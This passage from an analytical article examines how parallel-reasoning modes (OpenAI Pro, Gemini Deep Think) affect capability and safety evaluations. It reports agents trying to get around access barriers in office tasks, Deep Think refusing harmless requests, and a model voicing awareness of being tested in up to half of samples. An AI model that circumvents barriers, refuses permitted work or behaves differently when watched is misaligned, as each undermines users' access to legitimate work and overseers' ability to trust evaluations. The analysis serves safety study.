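| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | below 80% | 81.7% | 80%, the expert baseline |

OpenAI also ran Pro on a test of finding weaknesses in web applications, where both settings scored slightly above earlier models. It skipped Pro on a set of hacking challenges because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them.

The parallel setting added 6.9 points on general biochemistry, about five times the gain from the previous model to GPT-5.5. The single-chain score was therefore a poor proxy for Pro's ability on that test, although both scores were far below the level that would have prompted an investigation. Pro passed the expert baseline on practical knowledge, but GPT-5.5 did not. This difference had limited consequences because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and applied the corresponding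 safeguards.

All of these tests measure what the model can do, not how often it gives a harmful answer when it should refuse. The card's tables on disallowed content, planted instructions and mental health have no separate column for Pro, so they can't show whether its selection step favours safe answers.

Arithmetic can still limit how high or low Pro's rate of unsafe answers could be. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns in ordinary traffic would be flagged as potential harassment before any other safeguards. If Pro picked one of eight answers, its rate on the same traffic would be at most eight times as high, or 0.45%. That supports OpenAI's view for everyday use. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult harassment prompts, 17.8% of answers were unsafe, and picking one of eight could produce a rate anywhere from almost 0% to 79%.

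Both limits assume that the system returns one of its candidates unchanged. OpenAI describes Pro as a setting that "makes use of parallel test time compute", which doesn't specify whether Pro does this or writes a new answer from several chains. A merged answer could be safer than all of its sources if the model detects a contradiction between them. It could also be more harmful if it combines details that were harmless separately.

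### GPT-6 Astra

The Next Web (2026) reported in September that a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra would be available to paying users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model covers hacking ability, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring, but doesn't mention the Pro version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests at maximum reasoning effort. In one, agents doing office tasks ran into a barrier, such as a message denying access. GPT-6 Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards.

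The improvement is large, but a 19% rate would still matter in a parallel mode. If eight agents attempted the same task in a shared environment, the chance that at least one tried to get around the barrier could be as high as 81%.

### Deep Think refuses more, including harmless requests

Google published the comparison of content safety that OpenAI's tables lack. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares Deep Think with Gemini 2.5 Pro on automated tests:

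| Test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percentage points | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in text replies | −16.3 | Safer |
| Violations across several languages | −1.0 | Slightly safer |
| Violations in replies to images | +2.1 | Slightly less safe |
| Tone of refusals | +16.3 | Better |
| Following instructions while staying safe | −9.9 | Worse |

Google classed the additional failures on images as not egregious. It counts refusals of harmless requests as failures to follow instructions, and lists them as the model's main content-safety limitation. The card gives differences without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many violations remain. A drop of 16.3 points could be from about 17% to 1% or from about 40% to 24%.

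A selector that favoured refusals could produce this pattern, but so could training. Google gave Deep Think additional reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, along with a curated collection of solutions to maths problems. It also added protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Any of these changes could have affected how readily the model refuses, so we can't tell from the card how much of the improvement came from parallel thinking.

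Google's content-safety figures don't separate the effect of parallel reasoning from that of training, because Deep Think's training had also changed. Google could separate them by running the finished model with a single chain. If the violation rate stayed low, training would explain most of the improvement. OpenAI's Pro setting would suit this test even better because it runs the same underlying model as the ordinary setting, but the separate figures OpenAI gives for Pro cover capabilities, not safety.

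Google tested Deep Think for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on single-chain results. It ran its full set of frontier safety tests because of what it called "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and earlier 2.5 Pro models. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, Deep Think scored 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. In the weapons tests, Deep Think showed enough technical knowledge to reach an early-warning level. Google added protections as a precaution before deciding whether the model had reached the critical level.

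### Should developers test the parallel setting separately?

Critics have objected that OpenAI released o3-pro without a system card and that the card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not Pro. They argue that a system card should describe the whole system people use, not just the model. A company that considers a full assessment unnecessary should at least announce and explain that decision. OpenAI did so for GPT-5, telling readers what it had skipped.

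The company's reasoning is sound for clear-cut requests. Both settings use the same safety training, and if the model refuses a request on every run, any selector that returns one of the candidates will return a refusal. Ri and colleagues' findings suggest that many requests are like this. The argument is weaker for borderline requests, where the candidates include both refusals and harmful answers and the output depends on which one the selector returns.

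A developer would need about 500 difficult prompts in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 18% to 25%. Detecting a doubling from 0.056% in ordinary traffic would take tens of thousands of conversations, so the difficult prompts are the better place to start.

A developer could also learn something about the parallel mode without testing it, by running the ordinary mode repeatedly. OpenAI already does this for some dangerous capabilities. In its simulated network attacks, GPT-5.5 passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries, which shows what a perfect selector could achieve with those runs. The equivalent measure for harmful content would be the chance that at least one of 16 responses is harmful. If that chance were tiny, critics would have little reason to worry about the selector.

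Outsiders can approximate a Pro setting by running the ordinary model many times and having another model choose the best answer. This would show how one plausible selector changes the unsafe rate, but OpenAI's own selector might behave differently.

### Compute beyond the tested range

Even a developer that tests its parallel mode can only test up to some budget, and users may exceed it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The model solved 66.7% of the tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% within five. Performance was still improving at the token limit, so the scores partly reflect the institute's budget.

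On a harder test, a simulated attack on a company network, the model succeeded in one attempt out of ten. If the true rate is 10%, at least one of 16 independent attempts would succeed 81% of the time. But one success in ten is also compatible with true rates from about 0.3% to 45%, so the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts could be anywhere from 4% to almost 100%. A small test can therefore show that a capability exists but provide little information about how likely a large search is to succeed.

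More computation isn't always enough, though. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 for days against widely used, well-protected software, with many lines of investigation in parallel and a separate system to check the results. The model found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the main bottleneck was judging which leads deserved more work, not the breadth of the search. Adding more parallel lines would help little until the model or its scorer became better at choosing among them.

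Tests at very high effort are also harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the extra-high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured safety could improve with more reasoning even if its behaviour in ordinary use did not. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.
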